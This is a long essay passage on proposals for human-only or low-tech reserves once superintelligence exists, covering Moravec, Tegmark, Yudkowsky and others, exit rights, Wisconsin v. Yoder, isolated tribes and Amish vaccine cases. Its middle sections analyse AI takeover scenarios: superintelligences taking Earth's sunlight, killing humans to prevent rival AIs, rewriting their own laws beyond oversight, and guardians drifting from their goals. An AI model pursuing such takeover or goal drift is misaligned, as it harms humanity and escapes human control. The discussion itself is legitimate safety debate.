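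Human voters would therefore set the boundary, and robot companies would enforce it. The companies would obey because of their built-in laws and because their income came from human customers, but both reasons would weaken far from Earth. High taxes on large or dangerous facilities would lead companies to move their research to asteroids. If a parent company then went bankrupt, its space division would keep operating without customers or taxes, and could rewrite its own software with no voters to object. Bankruptcies would be common in the competitive economy that Moravec wanted. If 1,000 companies had divisions in space and 1% of the companies failed each year, with new ones taking their place, about 500 divisions would have lost their parent companies after 50 years.

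Moravec acknowledged this problem in *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile of him in *Wired*. He described the abandoned divisions as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that would use up the materials and sunlight around them, spread toward Earth, and eventually be tempted to use the planet too. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he expected the takeover to be quick and painless. When Platt objected that the system seemed unstable, Moravec agreed. He thought writing the machines' laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

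His 1993 essay had offered a partial remedy, extending the police clauses so that law-abiding companies would defend the planet. But he also expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy". The taxes and restrictions that keep Earth comfortable also slow its defenders. If the two sides began with equal strength, and the frontier doubled its strength every year while Earth's defenders doubled theirs every two years, the frontier would be about 1,000 times stronger after 20 years.

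Moravec was cheerful about this because he expected the machines to remember their creators. A book excerpt printed with Blair's interview describes an expanding region of computation that absorbs planets and simulates their living things in perfect detail, so they never notice the change. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated person would be the same person. Either way, the reserve would end, because its people would be living inside the machines that the boundary had kept out.

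### Tegmark's zones and sectors

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) described a dozen possible futures with advanced AI, several of which include places for ordinary humans. He offered them for readers to compare and did not recommend any of them as a plan.

In the future he calls a libertarian utopia, Earth has machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. The machine zones are enormous factories and computing sites with no biological life. Humans, robots and hybrids live together in the mixed zones. The human-only zones ban machines with human-level intelligence or better, as well as people who have enhanced their bodies with technology. Life there is much like life today, except that there is little poverty and most diseases have cures.

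Groups of humans created these zones early on by forbidding anyone in them to sell property to non-humans. The superintelligent AIs respect the boundaries because they have agreed on a system whose only rule is to protect private property. The AIs are vastly richer than the humans, but this does the zones little harm because the two economies hardly trade with each other.

Tegmark doubted that the arrangement would last. The AIs might merge, or the smartest might overpower the rest. They would not need humans for anything, so it is unclear why they should respect human property. Kurzweil had suggested that AIs would respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replied that humans owe their existence to their DNA but still frustrate its "goals" by using birth control.

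AIs could also take over a human-only zone without breaking any rules, by buying the land. In the mixed zones, land is the only thing humans can sell to the machines, and most owners there have sold them some for a permanent income. A superintelligence could be extremely persuasive. If machines alone could save a dying child, people in a human-only zone might campaign to allow land sales, and a single vote could then remove the boundary.

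A zone reserved for humans might end up empty. Tegmark pointed out that educated, well-entertained people may have too few children to replace themselves, which could drive humans extinct in a few thousand years. If each generation were two-thirds the size of the one before, a zone of 100 million people would have fewer than two million after ten generations and nobody after 46, or about 1,400 years. A zone of Amish families would instead grow and soon need more land, but the machines would own the rest.

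In another of Tegmark's futures, a single AI is in charge and aims to make human lives go well. The AI divides the Earth into sectors for people with different tastes, including sectors for knowledge, art, wildlife, parties and various religions. In the traditional sector people grow their own food, with no risk of famine or disease. Some rules apply everywhere, such as bans on harming people, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds local rules, and someone who breaks one can accept the punishment or leave that sector forever. The AI carries out every punishment, because a human who punished another would break the rule against harm.

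This AI would have none of the trouble that Bloomington or Green Bank had in catching violations. Everyone would wear a bracelet or implant through which it could watch, sedate or kill them. Even a farmer in the traditional sector who plowed with horses would wear this advanced policing device. An Amish settlement that moved there could keep its buggies but would lose much of its independence, because the AI would take over the correction that members now give one another and would limit how many children they had.

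*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes "reversion", another scenario on Tegmark's list, as a return to a pre-technological society "in the style of the Amish" that prevents anyone from building superintelligence. This would be relinquishment, since it works only if everyone reverts. The comparison also misrepresents the Amish, who have never tried to stop other people from inventing things and who buy many of those inventions. Enforcement would be especially difficult because the enforcers would have given up their best tools. Without satellites or computers, they could easily fail to notice that a distant country had begun making chips.

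### Graded spheres and separate planets

Another proposal sorts societies into "spheres" according to how much technology they have. It builds on the view, already held by many people, that outsiders should mostly leave uncontacted tribes alone and that indigenous fishing communities should be able to keep their methods without more efficient competitors moving in. After superintelligence arrived, people who live as most do today would be in roughly the position of the Amish now, and would deserve protection by the same principle.

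Under a proposal of this kind, superintelligences would not run countries of unenhanced people, and heavily enhanced people would live in space colonies or new desert cities. While superintelligent machines remained on Earth, they would be limited to a few kinds of work, such as curing diseases and designing equipment for space. People could move to a more advanced zone fairly easily, as a 70-year-old might do to get rejuvenation treatment on the Moon. But a low-tech zone might refuse anyone coming from a more advanced one, which seems unfair to people who regret having left.

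People in a sphere could also ask the superintelligences not to tell them the answers to scientific questions, so that they could have the pleasure of finding out for themselves. The proposal's example was the Riemann hypothesis. Leaks of such answers are especially hard to deal with, because a single sentence can reveal a discovery and people can't unlearn it.

The plan is generous to the machines, which would get more than 99% of the territory that humanity's descendants eventually settle, but there is no one to enforce it. Humans who leave uncontacted tribes alone do so because of human laws and sympathy, and a machine may have neither. The plan also can't satisfy people who object to what others do elsewhere, such as those who think nobody should colonize Mars.

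*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), the most recent of these visions, is less explicitly about a reserve. It argues that markets and democracy are the best way to govern even a distant future with advanced AI and countless inhabited planets. In its illustration, some planets are fairly isolated and mostly govern themselves. A few basic rules apply across huge regions so that planets can deal with one another peacefully, while smaller groups of planets accept stricter rules. Earth could be one of the isolated planets, with its own ban on enhancement.

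Residents of such an Earth would have reason to worry about both markets and elections. Goldstein and Salib consider it a strength of markets that resources end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who owned them first. But human-only zones would shrink in the same way if a superintelligence could outbid everyone else for land. Goldstein and Salib also warn that AI voters could easily multiply, and that democracies would need new institutions to handle this. An AI that started as one copy and doubled every month would outnumber the world's eight billion people in 33 months. A reserve would need rules that AI voters couldn't change.

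*On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 post, predicts that the Sun will be dismantled even if humanity stays in power. A commenter objected that under any roughly democratic government, most people would want to live on Earth in physical bodies, and many would want children. That objection also depends on the make-up of the electorate, and is reasonable as long as most voters have bodies.

| Proposal | Who draws the line | Who enforces it |
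|---|---|---|
| Moravec's Earth | Human voters | Robot companies with built-in laws |
| Tegmark's human-only zones | Groups of human landowners | AIs that have agreed to respect property |
| Tegmark's sectors | The ruling AI | The ruling AI |
| Tegmark's reversion | Humans | Humans without advanced technology |
| Graded spheres | Agreement among societies | Nobody specified |
| Goldstein and Salib's isolated planets | Voters, probably including AIs | Local and shared governments |

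### Earth's share of the sunlight

Some AI optimists argue that Earth would be safe in any case, because the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no reason to bother with one small planet. Yudkowsky replied by calculating how much sunlight the AI would have to give up to spare Earth.

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disk with a radius of 6,371 kilometers. By the time sunlight gets that far, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 149.6 million kilometers. Earth's share is the area of the disk divided by the area of the sphere:

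π × (6,371 km)² ÷ (4π × (149.6 million km)²) = (6,371 km ÷ (2 × 149.6 million km))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A superintelligence might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. If it left a gap so that Earth could have daylight, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy.

The small size of the loss would not give a superintelligence a reason to accept it. Yudkowsky compared the request to asking Bernard Arnault, a billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could pay without noticing, yet a stranger who asked would almost certainly get nothing. Arnault's fortune would cover about 2.2 billion such gifts, but there are far more than 2.2 billion things somebody could do with $77, so he is unlikely to fund any particular one unless he cares about it. Similarly, a superintelligence with another use for the last 4.5 parts in ten billion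 of the Sun's light would take them, unless its goals included something that lived on Earth and needed light.

Arnault does give to charity, as critics of the comparison pointed out, and saving a whole species is a more appealing cause than handing a stranger $77. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. Arnault's wealth doesn't explain why he chose those causes.

For the same reason, Yudkowsky thinks the size of the solar system is irrelevant. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more energy, but Earth already supplies it. An AI that cared about people could therefore look after them with Earth's resources alone. Having Jupiter as well would not give an indifferent AI a reason to spare Earth.

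Yudkowsky argues that if an AI sought only a few gigawatts and left the rest of the Sun's output alone, its makers would regard it as a failed product and build a more ambitious one. The AI might also build an ambitious assistant to save itself work. A reserve would therefore have to survive whichever superintelligence in the solar system sought the most resources, even if the others sought few.

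A superintelligence may also have an active reason to get rid of people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first. Residents of a reserve would be safe from being killed for this reason only if they were unable to build a second one, or if the first superintelligence stopped them without killing them.

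### Slight kindness

Other researchers accept the arithmetic but are more hopeful than Yudkowsky about humans' chances. If sparing people takes so few resources, an AI would need to care about them only slightly to do it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt bases his estimate on delay instead. He thinks keeping humans alive would mainly delay the AIs' industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. This would reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

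If an AI valued the survival of ordinary humans on Earth at one millionth of everything else it could have, it would leave the gap, because the sunlight it gave up would be worth about 2,200 times less to it than their survival. People often show at least this much concern for weaker creatures when they have to give up little to do so, and an AI might too. Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing everyone. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, not 99%.

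An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not give them a reserve. It might decide to improve them, just as a person who came across a young alien civilization might try to teach it friendship instead of leaving it alone or giving it what it wanted. It might keep a few thousand humans as specimens, as in the future Tegmark calls "zookeeper", or store everyone as a simulation, as Moravec expected. None of these outcomes would leave ordinary people living on Earth as they chose. A reserve requires the AI to care about the people who already exist and about their wish to stay as they are.

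An AI's slight kindness might also fail to protect people during the takeover itself. Redwood Research's estimate applies to deaths from industrial expansion, and Greenblatt doubts that such slight motives would prevent many deaths from other causes. Christiano's 50% includes wars during a takeover and cases where several AIs each care a little but can't coordinate to spare anyone. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back, and so predicts either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. If he is right, a slightly kind AI would have to value humans enough to tolerate enemies, which is a bigger sacrifice than giving up a little sunlight.

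### Trade and shared law

Another reply is that people could trade for their sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, an efficient country needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while its neighbor needs 50. If the efficient country makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours to end up with the same food, and its neighbor needs only 45.

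The example compares trading with a neighbor to leaving the neighbor alone, but does not consider taking the neighbor's land. Suppose a field feeds a person whose work is worth $10 a day to an AI, and solar panels on the same field would earn the AI $1,000 a day. The AI would gain more from hiring the person than from ignoring them, but it would gain far more from taking the field. The horses Gregory Clark describes lost their jobs for a similar reason, when their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

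*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* offers bees as a more hopeful case. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. The comparison depends on bees being the cheapest way to pollinate, and a superintelligence would probably be able to build something cheaper than a bee or a human worker. Even now, being useful has not given bees a place of their own, since beekeepers take the honey and move the hives where they like.

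Law might protect people better than trade would. If many AIs own property, each needs the others to respect its property. An AI that seized Earth would show that it robs the weak whenever it can profit, and weaker AIs might refuse to deal with it or join forces against it. Even a tiny risk of this could outweigh the gain. Suppose seizing Earth increased the AI's energy by 4.5 parts in ten billion but added a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. On average, it would lose about twice as much as it gained.

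The same kind of calculation also supports Soares's view. If leaving humans alive added a one-in-a-billion chance that they would build a rival able to take everything, the AI would do better to kill them. When the stakes on each side are this small, the outcome depends on tiny probabilities and preferences that nobody knows how to estimate. Confident predictions in either direction are therefore doubtful, and the safety of a reserve is too uncertain to rely on.

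Shared law also protects only those whom the lawmakers include. European settlers in the Americas generally respected one another's property while taking land from the people already there. Superintelligences could treat humans the same way if they agreed that only beings above some level of intelligence had property rights. They might find this harder in a world like Tegmark's mixed zones, where enhanced humans, uploaded minds and weak AIs fall between ordinary people and superintelligences. Every AI just above the cutoff would have reason to fear that it would rise. But if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, it would no longer need their trust.

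### The problem of the guardian

Each of these replies would be more reassuring if a powerful AI protected the humans. It would have to be strong enough to stop any superintelligence that tried to take Earth's land or sunlight, and an AI that strong could take them itself. The residents couldn't fight it or vote it out, so their safety would depend on its goals. A reserve therefore can't avoid the alignment problem of making sure that a superintelligence has the goals its makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to do.

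A reserve might still make the problem easier. Tegmark's ruling AI has to run a paradise, so it must understand what makes human lives go well, in all their variety. A guardian may only have to keep others out, which would probably be easier to specify. The simplest version comes from another of Tegmark's futures, the "gatekeeper", which Conn summarizes as a superintelligence whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another one.

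Even this job requires a lot of judgment. A gatekeeper has to recognize a superintelligence under development, which Bloomington's ordinance could not define clearly. The guardian of a human-only zone also has to decide who counts as an ordinary human. Someone with a pacemaker presumably does, but someone with a memory implant is a less clear case. An instruction to leave the residents alone doesn't settle whether to deflect an asteroid, cure a plague or stop a neighbor who is making himself dictator. The guardian will end up governing the residents if it always helps, but if it never does, they may all die of something it could easily have prevented.

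The guardian would also have to keep its original goals for as long as the zone lasted. Moravec's companies began with the right laws but lost them in space as they redesigned themselves. People who had given up advanced computing could not inspect a superintelligence for the same change, so they might not learn of it until the sky darkened.

Several guardians could watch one another, as Moravec's companies would. But guardians built by the same methods could share a flaw and all fail at the same time. Adding guardians therefore helps only if their makers have found several different ways to align them, or one that they know works.

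People who had an aligned superintelligence could ask it to protect a low-tech Earth, and it might be able to do so very well. Without one, they could agree on a border and write good rules for the people inside, but those rules would not constrain the machines outside. A low-tech reserve would therefore depend on alignment research done elsewhere, in laboratories that its own rules would prohibit.

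## Consent, children and the right to leave

A guardian that kept superintelligent machines away from a low-tech Earth would also keep the people there from getting anything useful the machines made, such as a cure for a child's cancer. Adults who asked for this arrangement could hardly complain, but their children never asked for it.

Several writers hold that a world of very different communities is fair as long as anyone may leave the one they live in. This test is convenient for low-tech zones because outsiders don't have to judge whether giving up a technology is wise. It works less well for children and for peoples who have had no chance to find out what they are refusing.

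### Freedom to leave as the test

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this theory in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asked readers to suppose that anyone could create a world by imagining it, and that everyone in that world could leave for one they imagined themselves. A world would last only if none of its members could imagine a better one whose members would accept them. Nobody could exploit the others for long, because the others would leave.

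Nozick then applied the idea to real communities under a minimal state. Each could be as strict as its members liked, provided that nobody had to join or stay. One might abolish private property, and another might ban electricity. He recognized that children don't fit the model. Somebody has to make sure they learn what else the world offers, and he did not settle who.

Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, went further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He described a society of communities that tolerate one another, with no higher authority entitled to correct how they treat their members. He accepted that some parents would then deny their children schooling or medical care. He thought a central power able to prevent this everywhere would be more dangerous, because it could also force its own idea of a good upbringing on everyone.

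Scott Alexander's 2014 blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* takes the opposite view of central power. In its thought experiment, a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands where any group of like-minded people can found a colony. A government called UniGov forbids wars between colonies and stops any colony whose pollution harms the others. It also blocks unwanted contact, so nobody may import televisions to a colony that wants to live without modern technology.

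UniGov's most important job is to protect children. Anyone who reaches one of its embassies gets a free ticket out, and UniGov will destroy a city that tries to stop people from leaving. Every child must also take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other colonies and how to move to one.

That class would be awkward in a low-tech zone. A teacher could describe an AI tutor, but a girl who has never used one can't tell from a description whether she would want it. If the teacher let her try one for a month, her parents could fairly say that UniGov had brought in the technology they moved there to avoid.

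*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, asks who would write the curriculum and who would control UniGov's army. The colonies pay taxes to a government in which they apparently have no say. This resembles the problem of finding a trustworthy guardian for a human reserve, though a human government would be easier to overthrow than a superintelligence. Kukathas avoids the problem by having no UniGov, but then no outside authority can help a child whose parents won't let them leave.

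### What leaving costs

Suppose life inside a zone is worth *z* to a member, life outside would be worth *o*, and she would lose *c* by leaving, counting family ties as well as money. She will leave only if *o* − *c* is greater than *z*. If *c* is close to zero, her decision to stay is good evidence that she prefers the zone. If *c* is very large, she may be miserable there and still stay.

The usual objection to exit-based theories is that a right to leave is of little use to people without money, schooling or friends outside. A farmworker who can save $1,000 a year would need 15 years to save $15,000 for rent and training in the city. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin added that girls in some traditional communities get less schooling and marry earlier than boys, so those with the most reason to leave can be the least able to.

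Kukathas replied that a choice can be free even if the person would lose a lot by making it. That is sometimes true, as when a banker would lose a large bonus by resigning. But the banker could still live comfortably, whereas someone who leaves a religious colony may have nothing at all. The Hutterites, distant religious relatives of the Amish, own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had no claim to any of its property, although they had worked there for years.

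Strict communities have a reason to make it hard to leave. The LessWrong reply predicts that if people could leave whenever they faced punishment, most colonies would shrink to one or two members. That seems exaggerated, because people also stay for their families and beliefs. But a zone needs some loyalty from members who are having a bad year, so removing every difficulty of leaving may be neither possible nor desirable.

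Lack of money is the easiest barrier to leaving to reduce. In a zone of 50,000 people where 1,000 turn 18 each year, about 150 of them might leave if they did so at the Amish rate. Giving each of them $20,000 would cost $3 million a year, or $60 per resident. Gaps in schooling take longer to fix, and a grant can't make up for a parent's refusal to speak to a child who left. A zone could at least promise not to punish relatives who keep in touch. It could also let people return, which the spheres proposal doesn't guarantee, so that teenagers would risk much less by trying life outside.

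### Wisconsin v. Yoder

American courts have had to decide how much schooling children need before they can use their right to leave. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and when three fathers in Green County kept theirs home after eighth grade, a county court fined them $5 each. Two of the fathers were Old Order Amish and the third belonged to a related church.

The Amish parents eventually won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a state could override a sincere religious practice only for an interest of the highest order that it could not serve another way. In testimony that Wisconsin did not challenge, John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, had said that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their church communities, because it took teenagers away just when they were learning to live as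 Amish adults.

The state argued that schooling produces informed citizens and adults who can support themselves. Burger agreed with those aims but thought eight years of school followed by training on the farm already achieved both. As far as anyone knew, none of the county's Amish had committed a crime or received public assistance, and none were unemployed. He concluded that one or two more years of school would do little good and a great deal of harm. Wisconsin had accepted an eighth-grade education as sufficient until 1933.

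The weakest part of the opinion concerns children who leave the church. Wisconsin argued that they would be badly prepared for life outside. Burger called this "highly speculative" and saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members. Yet in the same case, Justice Byron White quoted Hostetler's testimony that the church had lost members, and Justice William Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church where 30% had left.

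Burger also rejected the idea that the fathers could move to a more tolerant state, since the Constitution's religion clauses were meant partly to prevent forced migration. Telling an unhappy Amish girl that she can always leave gives her the same answer that the Court thought inadequate for Amish fathers.

Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children, Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller, what they wanted. The third, 15-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own beliefs kept her out of high school, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and proposed new hearings. Asking every affected child would not have been hard, because a 1968 survey found only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin. Burger answered that the state had prosecuted the parents without ever claiming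 that they were holding children back against their wishes. He left open what should happen if parents did so.

Asking the children is better than ignoring them, but a 14-year-old whose father faces a conviction is under a lot of pressure to side with him. A child who has been taught that high school endangers her soul may also side with her father sincerely. White's approach avoids this difficulty because he cared less about what children wanted at 14 than about what they could still become. Some might wish to be "nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers, or historians", and he thought a state could properly try to keep such choices open. He voted for the fathers only because the law required so little extra schooling.

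The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed that concern in a 1980 essay on "the child's right to an open future." In his view, parents hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them, and shouldn't close off those choices in the meantime. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro argued in 1996 that *Yoder* gave parents too much power over children's education. Torah Bontrager, who left an Amish community at 15, later founded a group that campaigns against the decision.

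Defenders of *Yoder* can reply that every upbringing closes off some futures. Hardly any outsiders become Amish, so an ordinary suburban childhood seems to rule out Amish life about as effectively as an Amish childhood rules out a career in oceanography. The reply is partly right, but an Amish childhood closes off most professions, not just one way of life. A zone could address both concerns by teaching its own skills while making sure that a 16-year-old who wanted to could pass the exams for an outside college.

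Most low-tech zones could not rely on *Yoder* anyway, because it protects religious practices. Burger wrote that if the Amish had rejected modern values out of personal philosophy, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, they would have had no claim. Douglas objected to this too, since the Court had recently excused men from military service because of moral beliefs that were not conventionally religious. A town that gave up AI because its people preferred life without it would have to ask the legislature for any exemptions.

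In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the decision to parents who objected to storybooks with LGBTQ characters. The school had to let their children opt out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025). The ruling strengthened religious parents' control over what their children learn, but did nothing for children who disagree with their parents.

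### Peoples who live in isolation

Nobody can consult the children of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal. The islanders have fired arrows at most of the people who approached, and India forbids anyone to come within several kilometers. In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary. In March 2025 Indian police arrested another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, who had landed briefly. Officials can count the islanders only from a distance. The 2011 census recorded 15, while other estimates range from about 50 to 200.

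Governments call such peoples "isolated" or "uncontacted", although most of them know that outsiders exist. The Sentinelese, for example, make tools from iron they take from shipwrecks. In October 2025 Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, counted 196 isolated groups in ten countries, most of them in the Amazon. Many are known only from traces like footprints and abandoned shelters, so any count is rough.

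Disease is the main reason for keeping people out. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from North Sentinel to the colonial capital, Port Blair. They soon fell ill, and the couple died. Portman sent the children home with presents, and they may have carried the infection back with them. In Peru, around half the Nahua people died after their first contact with loggers in 1984. Infections that are minor elsewhere can be deadly for a group with no previous exposure, and when everyone falls ill together, nobody is left to fetch food and water.

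Brazil used to send expeditions to attract isolated groups with gifts. Sydney Possuelo, who had led some of these expeditions, saw so many people die that he helped persuade the government to give up the practice in 1987. Officials now map each group's territory and keep outsiders away, and they make contact only if the group seeks it or is in grave danger. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency has records of 114 possible groups, but had confirmed only about 28 by 2025. The boundaries around unconfirmed groups are harder to defend because a logging company can dispute that the groups exist.

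A 2006 Peruvian law creates reserves for isolated peoples but lets the state permit the extraction of resources it considers a public necessity. Much of the territory of the Mashco Piro, probably the largest isolated people, lies outside the reserves. In 2024, photographs showed dozens of them on a riverbank near a logging concession, and a few weeks later they reportedly killed two loggers with arrows.

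In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* that leaving isolated groups alone would not work as a long-term policy. Small populations are vulnerable to accidents and epidemics, and illegal miners and loggers will eventually reach many of them. Walker and Hill favored planned contact, with translators and doctors who would stay long enough to treat the infections that followed. Survival International and many Brazilian specialists replied that such plans had failed before, and that the groups had made their wishes clear.

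Part of the dispute is about probabilities. Suppose accidental contact would kill 40% of a group, and planned contact with doctors present would kill 5%. Planned contact would then save lives on average if the chance of accidental contact was above 12.5%. If the doctors left early and planned contact killed 20%, the chance would have to be above 50%. The case for planned contact therefore looks much weaker on a guarded island than in a forest full of loggers, and it depends heavily on whether a poor region's health service will still be paying its doctors in five years. Governments could also lower the chance of accidental contact by removing the loggers, as defenders of isolation have long wanted.

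When people in an isolated group shoot arrows at outsiders, they are clearly refusing contact, but it is hard to know what they think they are refusing. Hill, who interviewed people after contact, believes that most isolated groups hide because they are afraid and would like some outside goods if they could get them safely. In February 2025, a young man from an isolated group walked up to a riverside settlement in the Brazilian state of Amazonas, apparently looking for fire. Residents tried to show him how to use a lighter. He went back to the forest within about a day.

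His visit suggests a policy between forced contact and permanent exclusion. Outsiders would stay away, but people could come out to a known place where a doctor could treat them and keep them from carrying an infection home. Something like this already exists in parts of Brazil and Peru. It gives adults a chance to leave, but does little for a sick infant whose parents have never heard of antibiotics, since telling them would require the contact that could kill the whole group. Keeping a cure from a child can be defensible in this case because delivering it might kill more children than it saved, but that justification will apply to few low-tech zones.

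### Vaccines and cures

Burger added in *Yoder* that a state may be able to override parents whose decisions endanger a child's health or safety. Amish schools in New York tested this limit on parents' rights after the state ended its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019. New York had just been the center of a large measles outbreak, with most cases in places where unvaccinated people were clustered.

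New York fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated children, according to the Second Circuit's *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). The maximum fine is $2,000 per child per day. The state fined one school $52,000, the maximum for 26 children for one day. The same fine for 100 days would have been $5.2 million.

The schools argued that the Amish are few and live apart, so their children pose little danger to others. The federal appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026. Nearly all the children were unvaccinated, which made their schools the kind of cluster that worried legislators, and isolation had not protected the Amish from previous outbreaks.

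The way measles spreads supports the court. If one sick person would infect 15 others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak shrinks only when at least 14 of those 15 are immune, or 93%. Two doses of the vaccine are about 97% effective, according to HealthDay's *New York Reports First Measles Death In Over 30 Years* (2026), so about 96% of people need to be vaccinated. A school where almost nobody is vaccinated can have an outbreak as soon as one visitor brings the virus, even if the nearest town is ten miles away.

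HealthDay reports that by late October 2026 the United States had counted 4,852 measles cases for the year, more than in any year since 1991. The epicenter was Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, home of the oldest surviving Amish settlement. *Two People Have Died of Measles in Pennsylvania* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that the first two people to die were unvaccinated county residents, but officials did not say whether they were Amish. *As a measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country* (ABC News, 2026) reports that more Amish people were becoming open to vaccines. The church's rules rarely forbid vaccination, so families could change their minds without a church vote.

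The appeals court also explained why *Yoder* did not help the schools. The high school law in that case had exposed teenagers to values that threatened their religious upbringing. A vaccine requirement, however serious a burden, does not affect what anyone teaches a child. The distinction is sensible, and under it a religious low-tech zone that wanted to refuse both AI tutors and AI-designed vaccines would have a fairly strong case against the tutors and a weak one against the vaccines.

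The Amish plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case*. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that on December 3 the justices refused an emergency request from a Maine father who wanted a religious exemption for his son, though two of them would have granted it.

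Most cures help only the patient, whereas a vaccine also protects classmates, so the case for overriding parents who refuse a cure has to rest on that child's interests alone. In 2013 doctors in Akron, Ohio, estimated that Sarah Hershberger, a ten-year-old Amish girl with lymphoma, had about an 85% chance of surviving with chemotherapy and would probably die within a year without it. Her parents stopped the treatment after it made her very sick. An appeals court allowed a guardian to take over her medical decisions, but the family left home before she could be returned to the hospital, and the guardian eventually gave up. Two years later Sarah was reportedly healthy, but she had received some chemotherapy, and a single recovery can't show that the doctors' estimate was wrong.

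The case shows that the right to leave can work against a child, because parents can use it to escape the authorities who would protect her. It also shows why judges hesitate. Forcing months of painful treatment on a girl who begs her parents to stop it is much harder to justify than giving her two injections.

A zone can reasonably decide not to build an advanced hospital, but it has a much weaker claim to stop a dying child from going to one outside. That claim is weakest when the illness is grave and the treatment is safe and effective, and gets stronger as the treatment becomes more painful or its benefits less certain. Waiting until the child can decide is often impossible. For example, gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, works best in babies who don't have symptoms yet.

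Allowing such exceptions need not undo a zone's rules. The Amish generally use hospitals, and Amish families in Lancaster County help pay for the Clinic for Special Children, which uses genetic testing to diagnose inherited diseases that are unusually common among them. A village that banned AI could similarly give a child a pill that an AI had designed, because the pill itself contains no AI. An implant that ran an AI system would be harder to accept, since the child would bring the banned technology home, but the village should still let her in if she needed the implant to live.

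Enhancements are different because a healthy child can do without them. A zone could refuse a drug that gave children exceptional memories. But if nearly everyone outside took it, employers there might come to treat an ordinary memory as a disability, and a child who never had the drug would find it much harder to leave.

### The fear of two castes

In *The Great Divide*, a collection of experts' essays from Imagining the Digital Future, the computing pioneer Avi Bar-Zeev expects people to divide into three groups. Some will build their lives around AI, others will reject it and live somewhat like the Amish, and pragmatists in between will adopt whatever has proved useful. He hopes the pragmatists will be the largest group. He fears that if either of the other groups outgrew them, there would be serious conflict and eventually a "permanent caste-like split".

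A difference in wealth or ability becomes a caste only if it is hereditary, so the important number is how many people move into or out of a low-tech zone. Suppose 15% of each generation leaves and nobody joins. A single line of descent, followed from parent to child, would have only about a 20% chance of still being in the zone after ten generations. If only 1% left, the chance would be about 90%, and a family's place in the world would depend almost entirely on its ancestors.

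Leaving could become rarer even if no one forbids it. As life outside comes to depend on skills, implants or drugs that people in the zone lack, each generation has more to catch up on. Bar-Zeev expects people who reject AI to be shut out even from things as simple as shopping. Governments could slow this by requiring shops and public offices to serve people who don't use AI, which would also help elderly people who never chose to join a zone.

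It isn't certain who would end up worst off. Another contributor to the collection, the philosopher Fabio Morandín Ahuerma, thinks people who learned to reason before AI will benefit most from it, while those who have known only digital life will become dependent on it. If so, a school without AI might give its pupils an advantage when they left, provided they could learn to use AI quickly.

The LessWrong reply to Alexander raises the uglier possibility that the islands would fill up with people whose labor the economy no longer needs, and that everyone else would be glad to have them out of the way. A low-tech zone would then be, in effect, a place of exile. Two signs of this would be that most new residents had moved there after losing their jobs, and that the government paid them to stay but would not help them leave. Toffler's subsidy for his enclaves could support either a free choice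 or exile, depending on whether people also had somewhere else to live.

### Risks imposed on people who refused

The right to leave doesn't help people who object to a danger that reaches everywhere. Most Amish people in North America have never used a chatbot, but if developing superintelligence carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would include about 4,200 of them.

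Outsiders also bear smaller burdens. Megan Peters, a neuroscientist who contributed to the same collection as Bar-Zeev, argues that poorer countries bear a disproportionate share of the burden from AI's energy and water use but have the least influence over how it is governed. Nobody asked people there for their consent, though they may not have refused the technology.

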